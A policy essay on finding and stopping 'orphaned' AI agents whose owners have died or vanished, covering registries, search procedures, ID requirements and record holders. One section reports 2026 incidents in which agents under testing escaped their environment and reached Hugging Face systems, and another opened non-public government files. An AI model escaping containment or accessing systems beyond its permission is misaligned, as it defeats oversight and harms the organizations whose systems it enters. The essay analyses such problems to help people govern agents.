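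Searching for lapsed records finds everything in the bottom row and nothing in the top row. How useful that is depends on how the bottom row divides between its two columns, and neither the FAA's nor GLEIF's published figures give that split. For example, the FAA's 132,100 bad records combine owners who had died with owners who had only moved. They also include scrapped aircraft, where both the aircraft and the link to its owner were gone.

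The top right cell is smaller in a register with frequent renewal, but it is never empty, because a principal can disappear the day after renewing.

### What carries over to agents

Contact details in agent registries will probably go stale in much the same way, because people move, change jobs, sell things and die, and hardly anyone's first thought is to update a register. Aircraft owners failed to do so even though the law required it and a valuable asset was at stake. Someone who has forgotten about an agent that does invoicing has less reason than an aircraft owner to remember its record.

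Agent records may go stale at a very different speed. Issuers created about 92,000 new LEIs worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, after some checking of each, while ERC-8004 attracted more than 13,000 unchecked registrations on Ethereum on its first day. The loss of one record in twenty per year was among people who had bought an aircraft. People who set up an agent in an afternoon could stop looking after it within weeks, as the servers that disappeared in three days suggest. Most of those agents probably stop running too, in which case the record is out of date but there is no orphaned agent.

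A searcher can also look for an aircraft's owner outside the registry, because the aircraft has to land somewhere and a mechanic or an airport manager may know whose it is. Companies usually have to file accounts, and somebody notices when they don't. An AI agent on a rented server has no airport staff who might recognize it and no accounts to file, so a searcher who finds a dead contact address in its record has fewer places to ask next.

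The most important difference between aircraft and agents is that a registered aircraft normally needs a pilot, while an agent can keep working with nobody there. If an aircraft with an outdated record is still flying, investigators can meet it when it lands and find the person flying it. Domain names are more like agents, because a website can stay online after its owner dies until the registration or hosting runs out. ICANN's tests were the best opportunity to count such cases, but they checked only whether the email bounced.

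## From a listed person who does not answer to a confirmed orphan

A bounced email shows that an address has stopped working. To show that an agent is an orphan, a searcher also has to establish that it is still running and that nobody can reach its principal another way. No agent registry is known to have a procedure for this. The procedure below borrows from American rules on shareholders who have lost touch with their brokers, a draft protocol for monitoring agents, and a speculative design for proving that someone has died.

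| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select a record | The registry and a reason to look at an entry | One agent ID, with whatever principal and contact details the record gives |
| 2. Confirm that the agent runs | The ID and evidence of recent activity | Running, stopped or unknown |
| 3. Try the principal | The contact details in the record | A reply, a failed delivery or silence |
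| 4. Check outside sources | The principal's name, plus a company number or date of birth | A dissolution, an insolvency, a death or no match |
| 5. Try a second channel | An address or number from somewhere other than the record | A reply, a failed delivery or silence |
| 6. Classify | The results of steps 2 to 5 | A dated finding that somebody can challenge |

### Choosing a record and checking for activity

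Step 1 can fail when the registry doesn't let outsiders browse. Drake's doesn't, and an agent there can also opt out of public discovery, so that a public lookup returns only minimal information. Outsiders can browse ERC-8004, but most of what they find will be placeholders.

Step 2 is harder because a registry of identities usually doesn't show whether an agent is still running. Drake's "operational" status, for example, can belong to an orphan or to a dead entry (the record of an agent that no longer runs), so evidence of activity has to come from outside the registry.

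Further evidence could come from the agent itself. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each agent send a short "heartbeat" message to a status server at a fixed interval of at most five minutes. If nothing arrives for two and a half intervals, the server marks the agent "unreachable". This status describes the agent, not its principal, so an orphaned agent that kept sending heartbeats would never be marked unreachable. An agent that ran only on the first of the month, whether orphaned or not, would be marked unreachable at most twelve and a half minutes after finishing its work, unless it signed off properly. The protocol is an early draft for organizations that monitor their own agents, so a member of the public searching for orphaned agents would also need access to the server.

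An agent can use one of the protocol's status messages to report that a task is waiting for a human's approval. Gosmar and colleagues leave such tasks out of their test for stuck agents, since waiting for a person is normal. But if a task has waited four months, the principal may not be coming back.

Outsiders can also look for running software directly. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) describes a scan of the whole public IPv4 address space, repeated almost daily for a year, for servers running Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Without using IDs, the scan found 152,137 addresses that responded as Ollama servers would. These were model servers rather than agents, though, and an address doesn't show who is responsible for it. A scan like this would probably miss the bookkeeping agent, because it calls a model elsewhere and may not accept incoming connections.

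The companies that serve the agent have better evidence. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) that whoever hosts a model receives and processes its usage data. The AI company could therefore confirm that the bookkeeping agent is still making calls, if it can tell which account belongs to the ID. However, customers expect hosts to keep this data private, and Stein and colleagues point out that usage is hard to observe when people run open models on their own hardware.

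Under Drake's design, a service must look up an agent's identifier before accepting the agent's token. The registry operator's logs might therefore show that services were still dealing with the agent. But the logs would also include lookups by curious strangers, so a lookup alone is weak evidence of that.

Recent feedback on ERC-8004 is unreliable evidence that an agent is running, although some reviewers label their feedback "liveness" or "reachable". Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a fake review at under six cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. Depending on the chain, they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated fake reviewing. Anyone using feedback to find orphaned agents would pursue many that don't exist.

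### Trying the principal

Often there is no contact address to try. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) covers the first 10,000 agents in an Ethereum registry, and only a small number of their service declarations included an email address.

The record may also lead to the wrong party. Xiong and colleagues found platforms that hold the ownership tokens of many agents at once, including 605 in a contract belonging to a project called Olas. They caution that a platform can register agents without operating all of them. A prompt reply from the platform would then not show whether anyone was looking after a particular agent.

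Even a correct address can produce a misleading result. An email asking someone to confirm that they are responsible for an AI agent with a 20-letter ID looks a lot like phishing, and an attentive owner may delete it. A reply may come from the bookkeeping agent itself, since it answers the firm's mailbox. The searcher needs to ask for something the agent can't supply, such as a code sent in a paper letter for the recipient to read out over the phone.

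American brokers, and the transfer agents who keep companies' lists of shareholders, have a similar problem when mail comes back. Under the rule as the SEC, the American securities regulator, published it in the Federal Register in 2013, a shareholder counts as lost once an item sent to the address on file has come back as undeliverable. The firm may re-send the item within a month before it treats the person as lost. Re-sending is sensible for AI agents too, because it catches temporary faults such as a full mailbox. The current text, eCFR's *Lost securityholders and unresponsive payees*, has a separate category for people who don't respond. An agent registry should also separate silence from failed delivery, because silence is much weaker evidence that somebody has gone.

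### Company registers and death records

When a letter is returned, the securities firm must start looking for the person. According to SEC (2026), a risk alert from the regulator, the firm must make two database searches for the person's correct address, the first between three and twelve months after the person becomes lost. That is fast enough for a dormant shareholding, but the bookkeeping agent would send about three more rounds of invoices before the earliest date for the first search.

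For an agent, the searcher also wants a new address, as well as any record that explains the silence. If the principal is a company and the agent's record includes the company's registration number, the match is nearly as exact as matching sign-in names in an employer's directory. The company register may still be out of date, because a firm can stop trading long before anyone files the papers. If the register shows that the company was dissolved, the searcher has to check whether anyone took over the business, because a successor may still be running the agent after a merger. An insolvency entry normally gives the name of a liquidator, whom the searcher can ask.

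Private individuals are much harder to match. Suppose an agent's principal shares her full name with 39 other adults, and one adult in a hundred dies each year. The chance that at least one of her namesakes died in the past year is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 32%. In that case, someone searching by name alone could find a death record that seems to be hers while she is still alive. A date of birth would remove nearly all of these false matches, but few people would want theirs in a public registry. The registrar could keep it private and do the matching itself.

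Finding no death record doesn't show that the listed person is alive. They may have died abroad or too recently to appear in the records, or the records may be closed to the searcher.

People might also tamper with the evidence. Hu and Fangting imagine a blockchain on which proof of death transfers an agent to an heir. Thieves forge certificates or bribe witnesses to have a living owner declared dead. Conversely, someone who profits from a dead owner's agents might suppress the report. Faking a death is profitable only if a finding of death transfers something valuable, so a registry could discourage it by making the finding lead only to further inquiry. Hiding a death would still be profitable, because the agents keep earning until someone reports it.

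### A second channel and a finding

The second channel should come from a source other than the agent's record, such as the hosting company's customer file or a company register, which may give an address for each director. The hosting company could forward a message without revealing its customer's name, which avoids some of the privacy problem. The second channel fails if the customer gave everyone the same address. The bookkeeping partners may well have given the hosting company the firm's billing mailbox, and then the agent would answer the forwarded message too.

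Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, suggest how to weigh such evidence. Their speculative system uses proof of an owner's death to start an agent rather than to find an orphaned one. Anyone who puts up a bond can file a claim that the owner has died. The claim then gains weight from official registries, groups of witnesses, and how long the owner has failed to reset a dead-man's switch. The stronger the evidence, the shorter the period for challenging the claim. Any authenticated sign of life from the owner cancels the claim.

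An agent registry could use the same approach with five possible findings:

- **Attended:** a person has replied and accepts responsibility for the agent.
- **Stopped:** good evidence shows that the agent no longer runs.
- **Undecided:** nobody can tell whether the agent runs, or the only evidence against the principal is silence.
- **Probable orphan:** the agent runs and two separate channels have failed, but no outside record explains why.
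- **Confirmed orphan:** the agent runs, a record shows that the principal has died or dissolved, nobody has taken over, and the challenge period has passed.

The sign of life is the weak point. Hu and Long want it authenticated, but an agent that holds its principal's key could produce an authenticated sign itself and cancel the finding that it is orphaned. The registry should accept only signs that an agent can't produce without a person. It should also keep confirmed findings reversible, because an executor may turn up a week later and take over the agent.

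### Three ways a search can start

| Trigger | Where the search begins | Orphans it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A complaint about the agent | Step 1, with one ID and usually proof of recent activity | Those that bother nobody, and those whose victims see no ID or don't know where to complain |
| An outside event, such as a dissolution | Step 4, working back to the records that name the principal | Those whose principal disappeared without a public event, and those whose record lacks the details for a match |
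| A search of all records | Step 1, for every entry | Those orphaned since the last search, and those whose mailbox still gets plausible replies |

A complaint is the trigger that requires the least work, because the person complaining has already done much of it. The bookkeeping firm's client has an invoice dated this month, which settles step 2. But a client who doesn't notice that the service has stopped may pay the invoice. An orphan that does something useful, such as posting flood warnings, might not draw a complaint until it gets a warning wrong.

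An event can reveal an orphan before it harms anyone, but only if the registry can be searched by principal. If it supports only lookups by agent ID, an official who learns that the bookkeeping firm has dissolved cannot use it to find the firm's agents. An index of principals would solve that, but it would also let anyone with access to it list every agent a person runs. Events do not help with owners who have deserted their agents, or with those who have lost their keys and let their contact address lapse, because no public office records either situation.

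A search of all records can find quiet orphans and deserters because it doesn't depend on complaints or public events, but it takes the most resources and produces the most false alarms. Periodic renewal would be another trigger, and would require the principal to act first.

None of the three leads to the principal of an unlisted agent. A complaint may at least reveal that such an agent exists.

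### How many orphans a search would find

To find an orphan, five things have to go right. The agent must have a record, the record must lead to the right principal, the agent's activity must be visible, the searcher must be able to establish that the principal is unreachable, and somebody must actually search. The share of orphans found is the product of the five probabilities, each one conditional on those before it. With invented numbers:

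0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0945

About 9 orphans in 100 would be found, even though none of the five factors is very low. If all five were 0.9, the result would still be only 59 in 100. The next table shows the result of raising one factor to 1 while the others stay the same.

| Factor | Invented value | Orphans found per 100 if it rises to 1 | Who could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a record | 0.5 | 18.9 | Lawmakers, and services that insist on IDs |
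| Record leads to the right principal | 0.9 | 10.5 | Registrars |
| Activity is visible | 0.6 | 15.8 | Hosting companies and AI companies |
| Unreachability is established | 0.7 | 13.5 | Keepers of company and death records |
| Someone searches | 0.5 | 18.9 | Whoever pays for searches |

Perfect identity checks at enrolment would raise the total by only about one orphan in 100, because the checks are already highly accurate. A government would find more orphans by increasing coverage or paying for searches.

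The priorities change for someone already partway through the procedure. A client whose invoice carries an agent ID has a record and proof of activity, and is doing the search herself, so three of her factors are 1 and her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Better access to company and death records would help her most. A registry operator that searches all its own entries has settled the first and last factors, so it can expect to find 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38%, of the orphans on its list. Its biggest gap is evidence of activity.

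All five numbers have to describe orphans, not agents in general. Even if half of all agents have a record, the share among orphans may well be lower, because someone who neglects an agent may also have neglected to register it.

### How many of the alarms would be right

A search also flags agents that aren't orphans. In another invented example, a registry lists 100,000 agents, of which 1% are orphans, and a contact test flags 80% of the orphans and 5% of the rest.

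| | Orphans | Other agents | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 1,000 | 99,000 | |
| Flagged by one test | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 640 | about 248 | 72% |
| Flagged by three independent tests | 512 | about 12 | 98% |

After one test, six flags in seven are wrong because the other agents outnumber the orphans 99 to 1. Each independent test multiplies the odds that a flagged agent is an orphan by 0.80 ÷ 0.05, which is 16. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 16 to 99 after one test, and reach 256 to 99 after two. But every extra test also clears some real orphans. After three tests, the remaining flags are nearly always right, but they miss almost half of the orphans.

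Testing agents that people have complained about makes a flag more likely to be correct, even without a second test. If one in ten of these agents is an orphan, 64% of those flagged by a single contact test will be orphans.

The jump from 14% to 72% depends on the two tests being independent, and tests of two contact details from the same old form aren't. The principal may have filled in the form three years ago, then changed her email address and phone number when she moved offices. She is alive and looks after her agent, but both details fail for the same reason. Suppose that among the agents the email test has flagged, the phone test also flags 90% of the orphans and 60% of the others. That leaves 720 orphans and 2,970 false alarms, so only about 20% of the flags are right, and the phone test has added very little. Checking the company register would add more, because moving offices doesn't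 make her company look dissolved.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also far too low for a registry full of entries for agents that no longer run. People who switched off an agent years ago have little reason to keep its contact details current. If half of the 99,000 other entries were dead in this way, and the contact test flagged 80% of those as well, it would produce 42,075 false alarms and the same 800 orphans, so fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be correct. A second contact test would hardly help, since the dead entries would tend to fail that one too. Only evidence of activity can rule them out, so checking for it belongs near the start of the procedure.

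### The bookkeeping agent, with a firm and with an individual

In this example, the agent's record lists the firm's company number, billing mailbox and office address, one partner's verified name, and the hosting company's name. The partners dissolve the firm in the spring. In June, the registry compares its list of company numbers with recent dissolutions and finds the firm among them.

The hosting company confirms that the server is on and still sending email. The searcher writes to the billing mailbox and gets a courteous reply within a minute, which she disregards. The office's new tenant returns her letter. The company register shows no merger or successor, but it has a home address for one of the partners, who phones and says she thought the other partner had shut the agent down. When the challenge period ends, the agent is a confirmed orphan, because its principal was the firm and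 nobody has taken it over. The partner could still change that by accepting responsibility for the agent, or she could look for the password and switch it off.

Suppose the same agent belonged to a man who worked alone under his own name and died in the spring. The record lists his name, email address, mobile number and hosting company. The registry can't match the record to a company dissolution because he had no company number, and it can't match it to his death because it has no date of birth for him. The search begins only in September, when a client complains about an invoice.

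Her invoice shows that the agent is running. When the searcher emails the listed person, the agent replies. The phone company has reassigned his mobile number to a stranger. Three men with his name have died since January, and the record doesn't show whether he was one of them. The hosting company forwards a message to him, but he had given it the same email address, so the agent answers that too.

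The searcher has one failed channel and two replies that a program probably wrote. By the rules above, the agent's status is still undecided. If the hosting company also had a postal address and a letter sent there came back, the agent would count as a probable orphan, but the same thing would happen if he had changed his number and moved abroad. A registrar with his date of birth and access to death records could have determined whether he had died or moved.

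## Agents with no ID or with a false one

A registry search can find only the agents recorded in it. In the invented estimate of how many orphans a search would find, half of the orphans had a record. The real share depends on which agents people enrol, and they may well leave out the ones they neglect. Some agents with a record are no easier to trace, because the ID belongs to somebody else or names a principal who exists only on paper.

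### Agents that nobody enrolled

Chan and colleagues proposed a scheme in June 2024 in which deployers assign the IDs. Someone who runs an agent without a deployer has to get an ID some other way, and many won't bother. If the agent also uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, there is no AI company with a customer account that could help trace that person. The hosting company may then be the only business with any information about the agent, and an agent running on a home computer has no hosting company.

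It is hard to tell how common such agents are. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agent products and found that almost all depend on the closed GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An AI company could therefore usually find some account behind a popular agent. But the survey left out agents that take engineering skill to set up, so it doesn't cover those people build for themselves.

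Agents that were already running when a scheme began are also missing from it, because it didn't exist when they were launched. An attentive owner can add an agent later, but an orphan has no owner to do it. If a national registry opened a month after the bookkeeping firm dissolved, the firm's agent would probably be missing from it for the rest of the agent's three prepaid years. China's planned mandatory codes would have this problem on the day they took effect.

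Sub-agents can be missing from the registry even when the original agent is listed. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can choose deployers that don't issue IDs. If the bookkeeping agent handed the job of reminding late payers to a sub-agent at one of those deployers and then stopped, the registry would list the bookkeeping agent but not the sub-agent still sending reminders.

### Whether neglected agents are the ones left out

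No study appears to have compared how often orphaned agents and other agents have ID records. Owners who are careless or who abandon their agents are probably less likely than others to have enrolled them. But some orphans had careful owners who died, and large companies, whose staff often leave, are probably better than hobbyists at enrolling agents.

An invented example shows how much the difference could matter. Out of 10,000 agents, 8,000 have careful owners, who enrol 70% of their agents and orphan 1%. The other 2,000 have careless owners, who enrol 20% and orphan 10%. Within each group, orphans are as likely as other agents to have a record.

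| | Careful owners | Careless owners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| With a record | 5,600 | 400 | 6,000 (60%) |
| Orphans | 80 | 200 | 280 |
| Orphans with a record | 56 | 40 | 96 (34% of orphans) |

The registry covers 60% of agents but only 34% of orphans. A publicity campaign that persuaded every careful owner to enrol, and no careless ones, would raise overall coverage to 84%, but the registry would still contain only 120 of the 280 orphans, or 43%. A voluntary registry's overall coverage can therefore be a misleading measure of how many orphans it could reveal.

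### Lent IDs and nominal owners

An agent's owner can also borrow someone else's valid ID for the agent to present. Unlike in the spoofing attacks described earlier, the ID's rightful holder has agreed to this. Chan and colleagues think people may hesitate to lend an ID because a borrower could permanently ruin its reputation. But the holder could also use the ID to buy something for someone else, as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor, and Chan and colleagues think such purchases would be hard to track or prevent.

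Checking the signature doesn't help, because it shows only that somebody had the key. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, so a valid ID doesn't even prove that an AI model made the request.

A lent ID can cause a search to miss an orphaned agent or to count an attended one as orphaned. If the borrower dies and the lender is alive, the lender may answer the searcher's letter, and the registry may count the agent as attended. If the lender dies instead, the registry may confirm the agent as an orphan even though the borrower checks it every morning. A living lender can usually revoke the ID, which would cut the agent off from any service that checks it.

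A nominal owner is a person who agrees to be named as the principal but has no real control over the agent, or a shell company, which has no business of its own and exists to hold things for somebody else. A record that names a shell company may be accurate, since the company exists and its number matches the company register, yet not show who controls the agent. The FAA had this problem with aircraft that trusts held for foreign owners.

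Company records are much less informative about a shell company than about the bookkeeping firm. An administrator may keep filing the shell's papers for years after the person behind it has died, so the agent doesn't look orphaned. Or the shell may dissolve over an unpaid fee while that person is still collecting the agent's earnings, and the registry wrongly flags the agent as orphaned. That mistake may still be useful, because it exposes an owner who was hiding.

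When a company registers an agent, the registrar could ask who controls the company, as banks do with many business customers. Later, a searcher who got a reply could ask the person who sent it to pause the agent for an hour. A nominal owner often wouldn't know how. The test isn't conclusive, because a nominal owner could pass the request to whoever does control the agent, but then somebody is evidently in charge.

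### Requiring an ID for services

The main reply is that an agent can't do much without other people's services, and those services can ask for an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that a telephone service could require one before an agent can place calls, and that governments could make banks ask for one when an agent moves a large sum. A service could also ask for an ID whenever an agent opens an account. An agent without an ID could still run, but it could do less.

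Chan and colleagues don't want to require IDs everywhere. IDs burden users, and they create privacy risks because a service could use them to track an agent across the internet, much as cookies track a person. They could also lead to unfair treatment if services started to rank users by information attached to their IDs. Since the broader effects are uncertain, Chan and colleagues would limit any requirement to services with a direct impact on the world, such as those that involve large financial transactions or contact with humans. For now, they recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

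The bookkeeping agent shows why it matters which services require an ID. It opened its accounts before the firm dissolved, and it never makes phone calls. It asks for money but doesn't send any, because clients pay straight into the firm's bank account. A requirement that covered only payments, telephone access and new accounts would miss it. To catch it, the mail service would have to require an ID before sending its emails.

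Requiring IDs is awkward for a mail service because much ordinary software also sends email, such as password resets and shop receipts. In their January 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues say that a service can easily require IDs if it deals only with agents, but that requiring them for all software could be infeasible. They suggest a separate "agent channel", which would attract agents by being faster or simpler than the channel for humans. It would be less effective if few agents used it, and an orphan that already had a working login would have nobody to move it there.

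A new requirement could still be a good way to find orphans that predate the scheme. If the mail service announced that from January every automated account must have an ID confirmed by a person, most attentive owners would comply, perhaps after a second reminder. Accounts still sending mail without an ID in January would be a much better place to look for orphans than the full customer list. This resembles the FAA's re-registration of aircraft, except that the mail service already knows which accounts are active.

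This method would fail if the service exempted existing customers, as services often do to avoid complaints. It would also fail if an agent could enrol without a human, as in Drake's registry, because the bookkeeping agent might read the notice and get itself an ID.

### A Let's Encrypt for agents

If services start asking for IDs, people who run their own agents will need an easy way to get them. Chan and colleagues warn that these people could otherwise be locked out of services or forced to use a deployer. They use Let's Encrypt as an example to follow, since it automated the certificates that websites need for secure (HTTPS) connections. A similar service could work with agent-building software so that an agent's owner could easily request and attach an ID.

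The history of HTTPS suggests that agent IDs could become widespread. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organizations pushed for it. Websites lose visitors when browsers show warnings about them, and agents without IDs might similarly lose business.

Let's Encrypt is a poor model for finding orphans, though. Its certificates show control of a domain name, and websites normally renew them automatically. A website whose owner has died can keep getting new certificates for as long as the domain and the server last. An equally convenient service for agents would give IDs to many more of them, but orphaned agents would also renew theirs automatically.

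*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes something close to such a service. In Web Bot Auth, an agent signs its web requests and publishes the matching public key in a directory, so that websites can check the signature. Singh, who is building a product in this area, argues that individuals and small businesses often have nowhere stable to publish a key. Websites can keep lists of trusted agents instead, but Singh thinks such lists can hold only tens of entries. A hosting platform can also sign for its customers' agents, but an agent then loses its identity when it moves to another platform.

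Under Singh's proposal, a directory company publishes keys for many small operators, and each operator keeps its own private key. The company must disclose how it checks its customers. It might check only that a customer has the key, or it might also check that they control a domain, or even who they legally are. Only the last check would give a searcher a verified name, and the proposal doesn't require it. The company can revoke an operator's key, and Singh wants websites to refresh their copies of the directory within minutes so that revocations take effect quickly. Revoking a key would help stop a confirmed orphan, at least on websites that check signatures.

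### Services that do not ask

Any service may choose not to ask for an ID. Akamai, which delivers web traffic for other companies, lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block agents with valid signatures. A shop that required IDs would turn away some buyers, and its competitors might serve them.

Payments look like the best place to require IDs because banks already check who their customers are, though a rule for banks would not cover much of the recent growth in tools that let agents make payments. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counted 46 tool servers that could make payments for agents in January 2025 and over 1,200 a year later. Many were for cryptocurrency, where payments can be irreversible and a wallet doesn't need a named owner.

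The objection is weaker where a few companies handle traffic for many websites. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that over 20% of the web is behind the network of one such company, Cloudflare. In 2025, Cloudflare began blocking crawlers that collect AI training data from new websites on its network, unless the owner chose otherwise. It could presumably do something similar with agents that have no ID, and most owners would probably never change the setting. That would cover many websites at once, but the owners of almost four-fifths of the web would still have to decide for themselves.

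Companies can also reward agents for identifying themselves. Bots in Cloudflare's verification program don't face its tests for automated traffic, because Cloudflare already knows what they are. This gives owners an immediate reason to sign their agents' requests, and Cloudflare doesn't have to ban anyone.

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent, signed its web requests at the end of 2025. Seven published a stable name and a list of network addresses that websites could use to recognize them. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers and used home or local network connections. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI.

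Staufer and colleagues took these figures from public documents and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation indicates. But these are popular products, or products of large companies, and their developers can afford to implement signatures. Agents that individuals have built for themselves are unlikely to do better.

Signing became more common in 2026. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* (2026) reports that by August, Amazon's AgentCore platform signed requests by default and Cloudflare, Akamai and Vercel checked signatures. Lumar still called the method niche on the open web. Meunier and Major's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), an IETF working-group draft of the protocol published on September 1, is further along than Drake's registry. Cloudflare could probably count what share of agents' requests are signed, but its 2026 review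 of AI traffic doesn't give a figure.

DataDome's *Agentic threats and industry trends defining 2026 so far* (2026) reports that 80% of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, because they rely on a name that any program could copy. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. It also sent requests under a false ChatGPT-style name to about 700,000 websites, and 79.7% let them through. DataDome concludes that most websites can't tell a real agent from an impostor, but some may not check because their pages are open to everyone. The test doesn't show whether the websites would have accepted a payment under the false name.

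Impersonation seems to be much rarer than weak identification. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests in February that falsely claimed to come from Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to come from ChatGPT. DataDome handled nearly 8 billion requests from AI agents in January and February, or about 4 billion a month, so these two groups made up about 0.6% of a month's requests. This share leaves out false names that DataDome didn't detect.

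Even a signature doesn't necessarily identify the principal. In Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, a "signed agent" is generally one that an end user directs, but the platform it runs on signs the requests, so a searcher would have to ask the platform who the customer is. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) would add a card with the signer's identity and purpose, but the signer writes it. If every agent on the web adopted these methods, a searcher would have many more companies to contact but few additional names of responsible people.

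### Recognizing an agent that does not identify itself

A website can demand an ID from an agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested whether a website could detect seven browsing agents, which operate a web browser on a user's behalf. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum, and ran each agent through it 1,000 times. They also had 56 students do the same tasks. A program they trained on the results could detect all seven agents, mostly from how the agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one.

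This might help a website enforce an ID requirement. But Wang and colleagues caution that agents may come to behave more like people. Their program was also trained on the same seven products that it then recognized, so an agent built at home might be harder to spot. Because the method identifies only the product, a website could learn that its visitor was probably Perplexity's Comet browser, but not whose copy it was or whether that person was still alive.

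### Two incidents in 2026

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes two incidents in 2026 that bear on whether ID requirements would restrain an agent that acts outside its limits. Both involved OpenAI's agents, so neither agent was orphaned, and both happened during testing, before the systems reached customers.

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The UN's scientific panel on AI called this "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how humans could lose control over AI.

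OpenAI itself disclosed what its agents had done. An orphaned agent would have no principal to look through the records and come forward. The hosting company or the AI company might do so instead, but it would have to trace the attack to one of its many customers.

In the second case, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed this in September, and a government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data. The agent apparently opened the files in June, so the government would have learned of it about three months later. It is unclear how much of the delay was spent tracing the agent and how much passed between OpenAI finding out and telling the government.

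Hugging Face and the Australian government could have learned whom to call from an ID on each request, but the agents probably would not have presented one. OpenAI had meant to isolate the July agents, so it had little reason to give them IDs for use on other companies' systems. If a platform signs requests as they leave its network, any requests an agent sends by another route will be unsigned. OpenAI already signed requests from ChatGPT Agent, but it may not have done so for agents it was still testing.

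Requiring an ID wouldn't necessarily have stopped the agents either, because ID requirements limit what an agent can do with a service's permission, and an attack doesn't depend on permission. A service can refuse an unsigned request, but an agent that breaks in has already got past some of the service's checks.

Missing or false IDs are a more serious problem for controlling misbehaving agents than for finding orphans. The bookkeeping agent has no reason to hide. If its software attached an ID to every email before the firm dissolved, it would presumably keep doing so afterwards. The ID would be missing only if the partners had never got one, or if somebody hijacked the agent and removed it. A hijacking would be especially hard to deal with because the misbehaving agent would also be orphaned, with no partners there to notice the change.

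## Who would hold the records, search them and act on the result

An orphaned agent with a genuine ID and an accurate record can still run unnoticed for years. An organization with access to the records has to look for it, and one that controls the agent has to stop it. These may be different organizations. Whoever holds the records decides who can search them.

### Five possible holders

The table compares five kinds of record holder. Where a scheme's designers have not settled a point, the entry is a judgment about what would probably happen.

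| Holder | Who can look up one agent | Who can search all records | Who pays | If the holder disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Services that receive the ID; police, perhaps with a warrant | The deployer, for its own customers | The deployer, and customers through prices | The agents it runs normally stop too |
| State-designated body | Unclear in China's case | Probably the state | Taxes or fees | The state can appoint a successor |
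| Competing registrars under one registry | Anyone with the identifier, but without contact details | The registry operator, but without contact details | Undecided; registrars may sell readable names | A successor restores the registry, but a failed registrar's customer files may be lost |
| Employer | The company's staff | The company's administrators | The company | The directory goes with it |
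| Public ledger | Anyone | Anyone | Those who register agents; searchers pay for their own searches | Copies preserve the history but not the current status |

A deployer has the most complete information about its own customers because it can connect an agent's ID to a user account. If it went out of business, it would leave few orphans of its own. Losing its records would matter more for sub-agents at other companies, whose links lead back to those records.

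A state can afford to keep records that bring in no revenue. It can also vouch for the identity of people who live elsewhere. Estonia's e-Residency program, which began in 2014, checks who foreign applicants are and then gives them a government-issued digital identity. The program identifies people, not agents, but a principal could use such an identity to sign for an agent, and the government would then know who had signed.

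Drake leaves contact details to the registrars, and each registrar knows only its own customers, so nobody can search the whole list by principal. The registry operator must keep an encrypted backup from which a successor could restore every identifier, but that backup can't include contact details the registry never had. When a registrar fails, the only way to reach many principals may be lost. Requiring registrars to deposit their customer files as well would prevent this loss.

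For employers, *SCIM Agent Governance Extension* (Kushwaha, 2026) proposes additions to the standard format companies use to share account records between systems. An agent's record would allow more states than on and off, and would specify the period in which the agent may operate. Administrators could then search for agents whose period has ended, which is easier than working out whose sponsor has left. People outside the company would still have to ask it for this information.

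*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-developed ledger for agents outside blockchains. Every agent gets a domain name, and a registration authority checks that the applicant controls it. The authority then enters each registration, renewal and revocation in a log that nobody can edit. Anyone may copy the log and index it, so a searcher could list every registered agent in an afternoon. Each entry must contain a domain, a version number, an address where the agent responds and a key, but naming a legal entity is optional.

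### Who is promoting which holder in 2026

Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, wants the government to identify its own AI agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that he told a defense conference in August that agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. He said agents need something like a digital birth certificate, as people and devices do. His office planned to start testing tools in the fall. This is the employer model on a very large scale. It might help an agency find an agent whose supervisor has retired, but it would not help the bookkeeping firm's client.

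Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, supports DNSid, a proposal to give each AI agent a lasting identity attached to a domain name. The proposal comes from Innovation Labs, a division of Identity Digital, which runs domain-name registries. Constantin (2026) reports in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* that Cerf joined Innovation Labs' advisory council in July, a week after leaving Google.

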